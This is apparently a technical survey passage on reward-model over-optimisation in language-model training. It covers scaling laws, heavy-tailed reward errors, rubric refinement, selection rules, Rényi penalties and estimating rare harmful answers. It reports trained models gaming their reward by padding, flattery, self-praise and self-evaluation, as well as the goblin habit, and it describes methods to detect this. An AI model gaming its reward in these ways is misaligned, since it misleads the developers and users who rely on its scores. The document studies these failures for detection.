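They also derive how reweighting by one score changes another. If $q$ is the true quality and $r$ the proxy reward, then for any prompt

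$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[q]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[q]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(q,\;\frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right).$$

When $\beta$ is small, the weight $e^{r/\beta}/Z$ is close to zero for most answers and very large for the few with the highest proxy rewards. The gain in quality then depends almost entirely on whether those few answers are good.

This is why a scorer's accuracy in its top percentiles matters more than its average accuracy. If a scorer is right about 99% of the reference model's answers and wrong about the 1% it rates highest, it will score well in a test on ordinary answers. But with best-of-99, 63% of the answers users receive would come from that 1%.

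### Quality peaks while the proxy reward climbs

Over-optimisation occurs when more optimisation raises the proxy reward but lowers true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they treated the score from a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the true quality, or "gold" reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against each smaller model and tracked both the proxy and gold rewards.

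The gold reward rose at first and then fell. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method and reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=a/2b$ and returns to its starting point at $d=a/b$, which is four times the KL of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested it successfully up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats.

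Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, so quality peaked later and higher. Making the language model larger hardly changed the KL at which quality peaked. The KL penalty worked like stopping the run early, because the gold reward depended on how far the model had moved, not on the size of the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that the result about the penalty may be sensitive to training settings.

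Random error in the scorer isn't enough to explain the fall. If the proxy reward is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid\text{proxy}=s]=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

With equal variances, an answer with a proxy reward of 3 has an expected quality of only 1.5, but expected quality still rises with the reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, the model may keep rewarding length long after extra words stop helping. Heavy-tailed errors can also eliminate the gain in quality, even when the answers resemble the training data.

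Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. Some methods train a language model directly on comparisons, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula fits them too, using win rates judged by GPT-4 to measure quality. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

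### How the peak depends on the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true quality of every possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a fraction $p$ of all answers relevant, people compare $M$ pairs, and training may move the model by at most $K$ nats. The gain in true quality then satisfies

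$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term comes from counting answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about any others. About $2pM$ of these answers are relevant to a given prompt, and the best of that many draws from a bell curve lies roughly $\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ standard deviations above the mean. Aouad and colleagues show that a suitable choice of comparisons can reach this limit up to a constant factor.

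The KL budget should therefore grow with $\log M$. Going from best-of-9 to best-of-99 adds about 2.3 nats, so by this rule it requires ten times as many comparisons. The theorem explains why quality stops rising, but not why it falls. In the proof, optimising the proxy reward harder never hurts on average because the proxy is the best estimate that the comparisons allow, but real reward models don't have this guarantee.

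Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold standard and trained smaller reward models on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each smaller model, they measured the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. For the smallest model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$.

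A curve in $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The evidence is therefore stronger for very slow growth than for the exact formula. If every answer is relevant ($p=1$), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the theoretical ceiling by only 37%. These results come from selecting and reweighting a fixed pool of answers. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and actual training to future work.

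### Errors among the best answers

Where would a scorer's mistakes do the most damage? Zhang and colleagues answer this in *Chasing the Tail* with a simplified model. They measure true quality by rank among the reference model's answers, so it is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A function $f$ turns true quality into proxy reward. It can put answers in the wrong order but leaves the overall spread of rewards unchanged. The KL after training then depends only on $\beta$, and the average true rank of the trained model's answers is

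$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,f^{-1}(u)\,du,\qquad\text{where}\quad w(u)=\frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}.$$

Here $f^{-1}(u)$ is the true rank of an answer with proxy reward $u$, and $w(u)$ is the weight that training gives it. At $\beta=0.1$, the KL is 1.3 nats, the same as for best-of-9, and the top tenth of proxy rewards gets 63% of the weight. With a perfect scorer, the trained model's answers average the 90th percentile of true quality. If the scorer reverses the order of the worse half of answers, the average drops only to 89.8. If it reverses the better half instead, the average drops to 59.5, and with further optimisation it approaches 50, the reference model's average.

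Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors at high rewards. In their calculations, a scorer that correctly orders only the best 10% of answers gets close to the ideal result at moderate KL. One that correctly orders the best 40% gets a nearly ideal result even in the worst case.

In this model, answers of equal quality always get equal rewards. This is an important restriction because a real scorer may prefer the longer of two equally good answers, and no function $f$ can represent that preference.

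To make a reward model accurate for the highest scores, developers need examples of excellent answers, which the reference model rarely writes. Stronger models can supply them, but the reward model may then learn those models' style instead of what makes the answers good. Zhang and colleagues tested this on health questions. They trained one reward model on pairs of answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and another on pairs from the model they wanted to improve. The first led to a lower win rate, 22.4% against 26.8% for the second.

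One remedy is to give each prompt a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3. A language model checks an answer against the criteria, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets. Another language model then compares the two highest-scoring answers and revises the criteria to reflect how they differ. This step can be repeated with new pairs. In one medical example, two answers about a dangerous blood clot tied at 18 points out of 20. The revised rubric, whose new criteria included one about urgent imaging, scored them 25 and 22 out of 27.

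The main experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open model, using GPT-4.1 to write the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini to check the answers. The rubrics differed in the answers used to refine them. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and "diverse" ones from 16 leading models. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, the finished version of the same model. HealthBench is a separate medical test with rubrics written by doctors. The last two columns give the share of answer pairs that each rubric ranked in the same order as GPT-4.1 did.

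| Rubric | Win rate, general | Win rate, health | HealthBench | Win rate, finance | Strong pairs ordered correctly | Weak pairs ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 31.3% | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
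| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The rows for one good pair and one great pair support the theory best. The rubric refined with great answers was less accurate on weak pairs but more accurate on strong ones, and training with it produced a better model in all three domains. The last row fits less well, because the rubric that produced the best model ranked second in accuracy on strong pairs and first on weak ones. Even the highest accuracy on strong pairs is below 50%, partly because Zhang and colleagues counted ties as errors.

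On health questions, the initial rubrics gave a lower win rate than the ordinary reward model trained on the model's own answers (21.7% against 26.8%), and rubrics did better only after refinement. In longer runs, models trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined with a single pair peaked early and then declined quickly. Repeated refinement with diverse answers delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

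GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results. Zhang and colleagues chose this so that a mismatch between writer and judge could not affect the comparison, but it may have inflated the win rates. The gains on HealthBench are better evidence that the answers improved.

### What overrated answers look like

A bad answer with a top score is often fluent and seems thorough. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding as typical ways trained models exploit a language model judge. Some models have also written long evaluations of their own answers, which can lead the judge to credit work that isn't there.

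Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, documented padding. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical questions, using a strong judge and a rubric for each question. Three leading models compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. They rated the trained model's answers better on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but rated the original's better on 78.4% without it.

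The trained model's answers had become much longer and made more claims, including more false ones. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics encouraged this, because about 90% of the rubric weight was for including something and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. An answer could therefore gain points by adding a fact, disclaimer or heading, and lose few points for being wrong or too long.

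In April 2026, users noticed that GPT-5.5 kept bringing up goblins and gremlins. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned the creatures than for other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, and the habit then spread to other parts of the model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that "we unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures."

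A single mention of a goblin in one answer does no harm. The fault became visible because goblins kept appearing across answers, and the reward could not have flagged it because it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned them.

### Scoring the same outputs twice

Suppose the 99th percentile of proxy reward rises from 2.3 to 3.5 during training. The highest-scoring answers may have improved, or the model may have learned to add something that the scorer overrates. The percentile would be the same in both cases, so the developer needs another measure of the same outputs.

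*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a check for reward exploitation. Every 20 training steps, the model answers a set of prompts unlike those in training, and two judges grade each answer. One supplies the training reward. The other is a stronger model from a different family that plays no part in training. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's fall, the model is probably exploiting the training judge. A constant bias in either judge could not explain this, because it would not change whether that judge's scores rise or fall.

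A growing gap between proxy reward and quality is weaker evidence if both are still rising. In the bell-curve example with equal variances, each extra point of proxy reward brings only half a point of quality, so the gap widens while the answers improve.

Mahmoud and colleagues ran a similar check with a panel of three leading models from different companies. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward, its scores rose sharply, while the panel's improved much less and levelled off. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

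An accuracy test before training would have made GPT-4o-mini look much more reliable. On the original model's answers, it agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and wrongly credited 10.3%. That 10.3% is a share of all criteria, while the other error figure is a share of new credits only. But training had concentrated on the cases that GPT-4o-mini got wrong. The damage also appeared on HealthBench, which neither GPT-4o-mini nor the panel had influenced. The score there peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

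The second scorer can miss the same flaws as the first. The padded medical answers won when the panel used the rubric and lost when it didn't, so better judges using the same rubric would have missed the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes an experiment in which training against a judge that reasons before it scores produced answers that the second judge also overrated. Those answers reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark.

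Human raters make different mistakes from software, but they can also prefer answers that only look good, and a reward model trained on their choices may have learned the same weakness. It is more useful for raters to review outputs from the top 1% of proxy reward than a random sample, which would contain few of them. The developer can sample the top 1% separately and mix those outputs with ordinary ones, hiding the scores from the raters.

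## When errors in the reward are heavy-tailed

If errors are independent of quality and both follow bell curves, answers with higher proxy rewards are still better on average. This can fail when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that a model can then reach an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from the reference model stays close to zero and its answers get no better. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

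### The price of a rare high score

Let $S(t)$ be the share of the reference model's answers with a proxy reward above $t$. Suppose training makes these answers more common, so that they appear with probability $p$, but doesn't otherwise change the relative frequencies of answers. They then contribute at least $pt$ to the mean reward, and the KL divergence is

$$p\log\frac{p}{S(t)}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-S(t)}\;\le\;p\log\frac{1}{S(t)}.$$

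A unit of reward therefore requires at most about $\log(1/S(t))/t$ nats. This bound is 1 nat at every $t$ if $S(t)=e^{-t}$, and it rises with $t$ for a bell curve. For a heavy tail, it falls towards zero as $t$ grows, because $S(t)$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose a reference model's rewards exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, for $t$ of 1 or more. Its mean reward is 2. One answer in a trillion scores above a million, and such answers average two million. A model that gives them once in a thousand tries therefore gains about 2,000 points of mean reward. The table shows other ways to make the same gain.

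| Threshold | Share above it, reference model | Share above it, new model | Rise in mean reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 | about 2,000 | 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 | about 2,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | about 2,000 | 0.02 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> | 1 in a million | about 2,000 | 0.00003 |

With an exponential tail, $S(t)=e^{-t}$, a large increase in the mean requires a large KL divergence from the original distribution. Keeping only the answers above 10 raises the mean from 1 to 11 and produces a divergence of 10 nats. The smallest divergence that any reweighting needs to achieve the same gain is 7.6 nats. Giving answers above a million once in a thousand tries would raise the mean by about 1,000 and require a divergence of about 1,000 nats.

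### What the theorems assume

The first theorem generalises the table. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any target $M$ and any limit $\delta>0$, there is another distribution with a mean above $M$ and a KL divergence from the original below $\delta$. Kwa and colleagues extend this to language models, provided the reward depends only on the finished text, as in standard RLHF. Neither result requires errors to be independent of quality.

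If true quality has a light tail, a limit on KL does limit mean quality, and the possible gain shrinks to nothing as the KL goes to zero. For example, if quality is normally distributed, no model within 0.02 nats of the reference can improve average quality by more than 0.2 standard deviations. So if quality is light-tailed but errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed, some models have arbitrarily high mean reward and mean quality no higher than the reference model's.

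The result is reassuring when errors are light-tailed. Suppose quality and error are independent and light-tailed, quality has no upper limit, and the proxy reward has a continuous distribution. Then the mean quality of the optimal model grows without limit as the penalty weight $\beta$ in RLHF falls towards zero.

RLHF's exact solution multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reward $r$ is quality $q$ plus error $\varepsilon$, this factor splits into $e^{q/\beta}\cdot e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$. The second part favours answers with large errors, but because the errors are independent of quality, these answers are no better or worse than others. The distribution of quality is therefore the same as if the developer had trained on true quality with the same $\beta$, and the only harm the errors do is use up some of the KL budget. If the errors have a heavy tail, however, the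 average of $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so the exact solution doesn't exist.

Kwa and colleagues find a similar split when a developer discards answers with a proxy reward below a threshold and then raises the threshold. If the errors are independent, heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense, and sufficiently heavier-tailed than quality, the mean quality of the remaining answers eventually returns to the reference model's. In an invented example, half of all answers have quality 10, the other half have quality 0, and errors exceed $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, for $x$ of 1 or more.

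| Proxy reward above | Share of all answers kept | Good answers among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 50% | 99% |
| 20 | 0.63% | 80% |
| 100 | 0.011% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 50.5% |

An answer in the top half of proxy rewards is almost certainly good, but one in the top millionth is about as likely to be bad as good. Reaching a reward of 1,000 takes a rare, large error, and an extra 10 points of real quality barely change the odds of reaching it. If errors instead exceeded $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, good answers would make up 99.995% of those kept at every threshold above 10.

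Light tails alone don't guarantee a good result. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The scorer makes errors only on answers within one standard deviation of average quality. Those errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation 2 and average zero at every level of quality. The highest rewards go almost entirely to answers in this middle band with large positive errors, because answers above the band get no positive errors. As the reward threshold rises, mean quality levels off instead of growing without limit. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as average quality, but with these numbers it is one standard deviation above average, because answers at the top of the band need the smallest errors to pass the threshold. They favor dependence between error and quality as the explanation for the fall in quality that Gao and colleagues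 measured, though they allow that those reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad models with high rewards exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty weight, it is more likely that reward and KL both grow without limit, in which case quality might still improve. They are more worried about training that aims for a fixed KL, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* did. Once the mean reward is large, a model can increase it further with more extreme exploits, and the easiest way to stay within the KL limit is to give up quality. They argue this informally from a toy model and offer no experiment to support it.

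### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat.

One of their tools was the Hill estimator, which measures how quickly the largest values thin out. With the values sorted from largest to smallest as $x_{(1)},x_{(2)},\dots$, the estimate from the top $k$ is

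$$\hat h=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{x_{(i)}}{x_{(k+1)}}.$$

For a tail that falls as $1/t^a$, the estimate should settle near $1/a$, or about 0.5 for the $1/t^2$ tail above. Researchers plot the estimate for many values of $k$ and look for a flat stretch, which suggests a heavy tail.

Starling's rewards for the Llama texts looked roughly like a bell curve, and the Hill estimate never settled. The OpenAssistant model's rewards for random tokens also looked light-tailed. Starling's rewards for random tokens were harder to interpret, because their tail was heavier than a bell curve's but the Hill estimate was about 0.20 at high values and fluctuated at lower ones. A stable 0.20 would mean a heavy tail that falls as $1/t^5$. Kwa and colleagues consider the result compatible with a light tail and give more weight to the Llama texts, because a chat model is a more realistic reference than random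 tokens.

A sample of 16,000 texts is very unlikely to contain an answer that appears once in a trillion tries. The researchers therefore also searched for high-scoring text directly, using Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method designed to find strings of tokens that break a model's refusals. After 1,000 rounds, the best string scored about 2.6 points above Llama's average. Its log-probability under Llama was −1,340, an average of about −10 for each of its 133 tokens.

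A model that produced this string 1% of the time would gain 0.026 points of mean reward, with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference model. With the same KL divergence, a developer could instead keep only the best 1.6 answers in a million. To raise mean reward by one point with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, a string this improbable would have to score about 66,000 points above average. An adversarial string therefore poses the kind of threat the theorem describes only if its reward is enormous or the reference model has a realistic chance of writing it.

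This evidence makes heavy tails unlikely for these two reward models, but the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings. It also measured the proxy reward rather than the error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed reward is strong evidence of light-tailed errors, because extreme quality would otherwise have to cancel out extreme errors.

Rewards from other sources could be heavy-tailed. A trading agent's would be if it were rewarded with its profits, because financial returns are heavy-tailed. Capping the reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. If rewards range from 0 to 1, a model 0.02 nats from the reference can't raise its mean reward by more than 0.1. But a trading agent with capped rewards would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Models also learned to exploit the rubric scores in the previous section, even though those scores are capped.

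Training can make a reward tail heavier. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, trained Qwen3-1.7B to attack a recent open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They fed Qwen's raw token IDs into the reward model without the prompt, so that nonsense could earn high rewards. When they trained with a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a bell curve's, and the score from a second reward model rose and then fell. However, such a tail need not be heavy in the formal sense, and the theorem concerns the reference model's rewards, not those of a model already trained to attack the reward model.

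### Choosing a selection rule for each prompt

If the shape of the reward distribution affects how far a score can be trusted, the selection rule could adapt to that shape. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) propose a version of best-of-n that adapts separately for each prompt. It chooses among $N$ sampled answers using rewards scaled between 0 and 1.

The method interpolates between two existing rules. The optimistic rule picks an answer with probability proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, which approaches ordinary best-of-n as $\lambda$ gets small. The pessimistic rule uses weights of $1+r/\lambda$ instead. With $\lambda=0.1$, an answer that scores 0.9 is 55 times as likely to be picked as one that scores 0.5 under the optimistic rule, but only 1.7 times as likely under the pessimistic one. Best-of-Tails uses the weight

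$$w(r)=\Big[1+(\alpha-1)\frac r\lambda\Big]^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

which gives the optimistic rule as $\alpha$ approaches 1 and the pessimistic one at $\alpha=2$. At $\alpha=1.5$, the ratio in this example is 2.5.

To set $\alpha$, the method applies the Hill estimator to the gaps between the rewards and the maximum of 1:

$$\hat\kappa=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1-r_{(K+1)}}{1-r_{(i)}},\qquad \alpha=1+\frac{\hat\kappa}{\hat\kappa+\kappa_0}.$$

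Hsu and colleagues set $K$ to about $\sqrt N$ and usually set $\kappa_0$ to the median estimate across prompts. Suppose $K=3$, $\kappa_0=0.1$ and the four highest rewards are 0.98, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.84. Then $\hat\kappa$ is 1.39 and $\alpha$ is 1.93, close to the pessimistic rule. If the four highest are 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, $\hat\kappa$ is 0.04 and $\alpha$ is 1.29.

Hsu and colleagues call the first case heavy-tailed, but they use the term differently from Kwa and colleagues. In their model, the share of answers within $u$ of the maximum is $u^{1/\kappa}$. When $\kappa=10$, a "heavy" tail, 63% of answers score above 0.99, compared with one in 10<sup>20</sup> when $\kappa=0.1$, a "light" tail. Catastrophic Goodhart requires rare answers with enormous rewards, which are impossible when scores are capped at 1. The advice to be pessimistic when the tail is heavy therefore doesn't follow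 from the theorems above, and applying it to unbounded rewards would confuse two unrelated properties.

Hsu and colleagues justify the rule with an upper bound on how far the selected answers fall short of the best possible ones. When many answers score near the maximum, the term that multiplies the scorer's error grows much faster for the optimistic rule as $\lambda$ shrinks. When high scores are very rare, the optimistic rule gains more reward. This comparison motivates the rule but doesn't prove that it is best, because it uses approximate bounds rather than the shortfalls themselves.

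They tested Best-of-Tails on two sets of mathematics problems and one of multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry, with three small language models and four reward models. As $N$ rose to 1,024, best-of-n typically increased accuracy at first and then lost some of the gain, while the pessimistic rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally avoided both problems. It beat every alternative with Mistral-7B on competition mathematics when Gemma-RM supplied the rewards. But in one of the multiple-choice tests it was only as good as best-of-n, and with Gemma-2-2B on school mathematics it was only as good as the pessimistic rule. Results were similar on open-ended requests, but there they used another reward model's scores as a proxy for true quality.

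The estimates of $\kappa$ are noisy, since even at $N=1{,}024$ each uses only 32 scores. Hsu and colleagues warn against relying on them with fewer than about 50 samples or when the reward distribution has several peaks. The estimates also can't distinguish a prompt with many excellent answers from one with many overrated answers, because they use only the proxy reward. Better average accuracy doesn't show that the method becomes cautious on the right prompts.

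### A penalty that charges for rare outputs

Another remedy is to replace the KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind *Chasing the Tail*, use the Rényi divergence, which for an order $\alpha$ above 1 is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac1{\alpha-1}\log\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1, and higher orders give more weight to answers that the new model has made much more likely. In the table of thresholds above, the KL divergence falls from 1.5 nats to almost zero, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 13.8 nats in every row.

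Their main theorem for RLHF covers rewards whose chance of lying more than $t$ from the reference model's mean falls at least as fast as $e^{-(t/c)^\theta}$, for some scale $c$ and up to a constant factor. A bell curve has $\theta=2$, an exponential tail has $\theta=1$, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. For such rewards, the rise in mean proxy reward is at most

$$C\Big(2^{1/\theta}\big[D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})+C_{\alpha,\theta}\big]^{1/\theta}+2\Big),$$

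where $C$ measures the spread of the rewards and $C_{\alpha,\theta}$ depends only on $\alpha$ and $\theta$. A fixed Rényi budget therefore limits the reward, which a fixed KL budget doesn't do when $\theta$ is below 1.

The guarantee rules out unlimited inflation of the reward but not substantial inflation, because its constants remain even when the divergence is zero. A $1/t^2$ tail is too heavy for the theorem to apply at any $\theta$. The guarantee also limits only the proxy reward, so true quality could stay flat or fall even when the limit holds.

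Zhang and colleagues derive a similar limit for best-of-n. The Rényi divergence of best-of-n is at most $\log n$, so the mean of these rewards can grow no faster than about $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. For best-of-99, the order-2 divergence is 3.9 nats, against a KL of 3.6. Best-of-n can't concentrate on one-in-a-trillion answers without drawing a vast number of samples, so it avoids the extreme cases in the table. It can still pick overrated answers, as in the example with good and bad answers.

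To test the penalty, they made a reward heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score from a small reward model to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping its sign. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the resulting scores. At the 8th power, a score of 2 becomes 256 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561, so the order of answers stays the same but a few of them dominate the average. They used a stronger reward model, which played no part in training, as a proxy for true quality.

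With a KL penalty and the transformed rewards, the proxy reward generally kept rising, but the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, that score typically rose and levelled off. This fits the theory, but a Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than the KL divergence, so the same weight gives a stricter penalty. Some of the benefit may come from that strictness, and a KL penalty with a larger weight might have produced part of the same benefit.

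### Why mean reward and KL can both look good

Developers often summarise a training run by its mean proxy reward and its KL divergence. Suppose the reference model's rewards follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except that a fault in the scorer gives one answer in a trillion a reward of 1,000. Model A improves every answer by one point. Model B writes these misscored answers once in a thousand tries and otherwise matches the reference model.

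Both models raise the mean reward by 1. Model A's KL divergence is 0.5 nats, and Model B's is 0.02. On a plot of reward against KL, Model B would look better because it has the same gain with about a twenty-fifth of the divergence.

Like the mean reward, the KL divergence hides the problem because it is an average, in this case of the log-ratios of new to old probability. For Model B, the log-ratio is −0.001 on 999 answers in 1,000 and 20.7 on the remaining one, which is now a billion times more likely than before. The problem would show up in the largest log-ratios and in the highest rewards.

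The 99th percentile of reward rises from 2.3 to 3.3 for Model A but barely moves for Model B, whose faulty answers all lie beyond the 99.9th percentile. Even the maximum would reveal Model B's faulty answers only if the sample contained one, and a sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of containing none.

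## Measuring rare harmful answers to a single prompt

A safety test with one answer per prompt will usually miss a failure that occurs once in a thousand answers. To see how much such tests miss, Angell and colleagues tested five safety-trained open models on the 313 StrongREJECT requests. For each request, they compared one greedy answer with 10,000 answers sampled at temperature 1.0. They used no jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. An answer counted as harmful if its harm score reached 0.75.

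| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to only about five of the 313 requests in the greedy test. With 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to nearly three-quarters of them.

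### Why "at least one in 10,000" is not a harm rate

A request counts towards the last column if at least one of its 10,000 answers was harmful. The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is therefore compatible with any overall share of harmful answers from 0.0074% to 74%.

The figure also grows with the number of samples. With a harm probability of 0.0001, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1% in 100 tries, 10% in 1,000 and 63% in 10,000. The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000 would put 63% of the requests that the model always refuses in the last column.

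Even the ranking of models can depend on the number of samples. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples. To see how this can happen, suppose each sample from model X has a 0.01 probability of being harmful on 20% of requests and zero on the rest, while for model Y the probability is 0.001 on 60% of requests and zero on the rest. After 100 samples per request, X has given at least one harmful answer to about 13% of requests and Y to 6%. After 10,000 samples, X has done so on 20% and Y on 60%.

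X is more dangerous than Y if each person asks once, because its average harm probability is 0.002, compared with 0.0006 for Y. But if people resend a refused request thousands of times, Y is more dangerous, because they eventually get a harmful answer to three times as many requests. A tester who knew the harm probability of each request could work out which model is more dangerous in either case.

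Direct sampling, also called naive Monte Carlo, estimates the probability of harm by counting harmful answers. When harm is rare, the estimate's relative standard error is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of harmful answers. Reducing that error to 10% takes about 100 harmful answers, which means a million samples if the harm probability is one in 10,000. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. If none of the 10,000 answers is harmful, the 95% upper confidence bound is still about 0.0003. Even this imprecise test, with 10,000 answers per prompt, required 3.13 million answers per model.

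### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of samples by drawing them from a different model. The tester takes answers from a proposal model, which gives harmful answers more often than the target model under test. The tester then multiplies each harmful answer by a weight, which is its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the proposal model. Harmless answers count as zero. The average over all answers, harmful and harmless, is the estimate:

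$$\hat Q=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i),\qquad x_i\sim q.$$

Here $k$ is the number of samples, $p$ is the target model's distribution of answers to the prompt, $q$ is the proposal model's, and $h(x)$ is 1 if the judge classifies answer $x$ as harmful and 0 otherwise. To find $p(x_i)$, the tester runs the finished answer through the target model and multiplies the probabilities that model assigns to the tokens.

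The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions equals the true harm probability $Q$. The proof is one line, because $q$ cancels:

$$\mathbb E_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}h(x)\right]=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,h(x)=Q.$$

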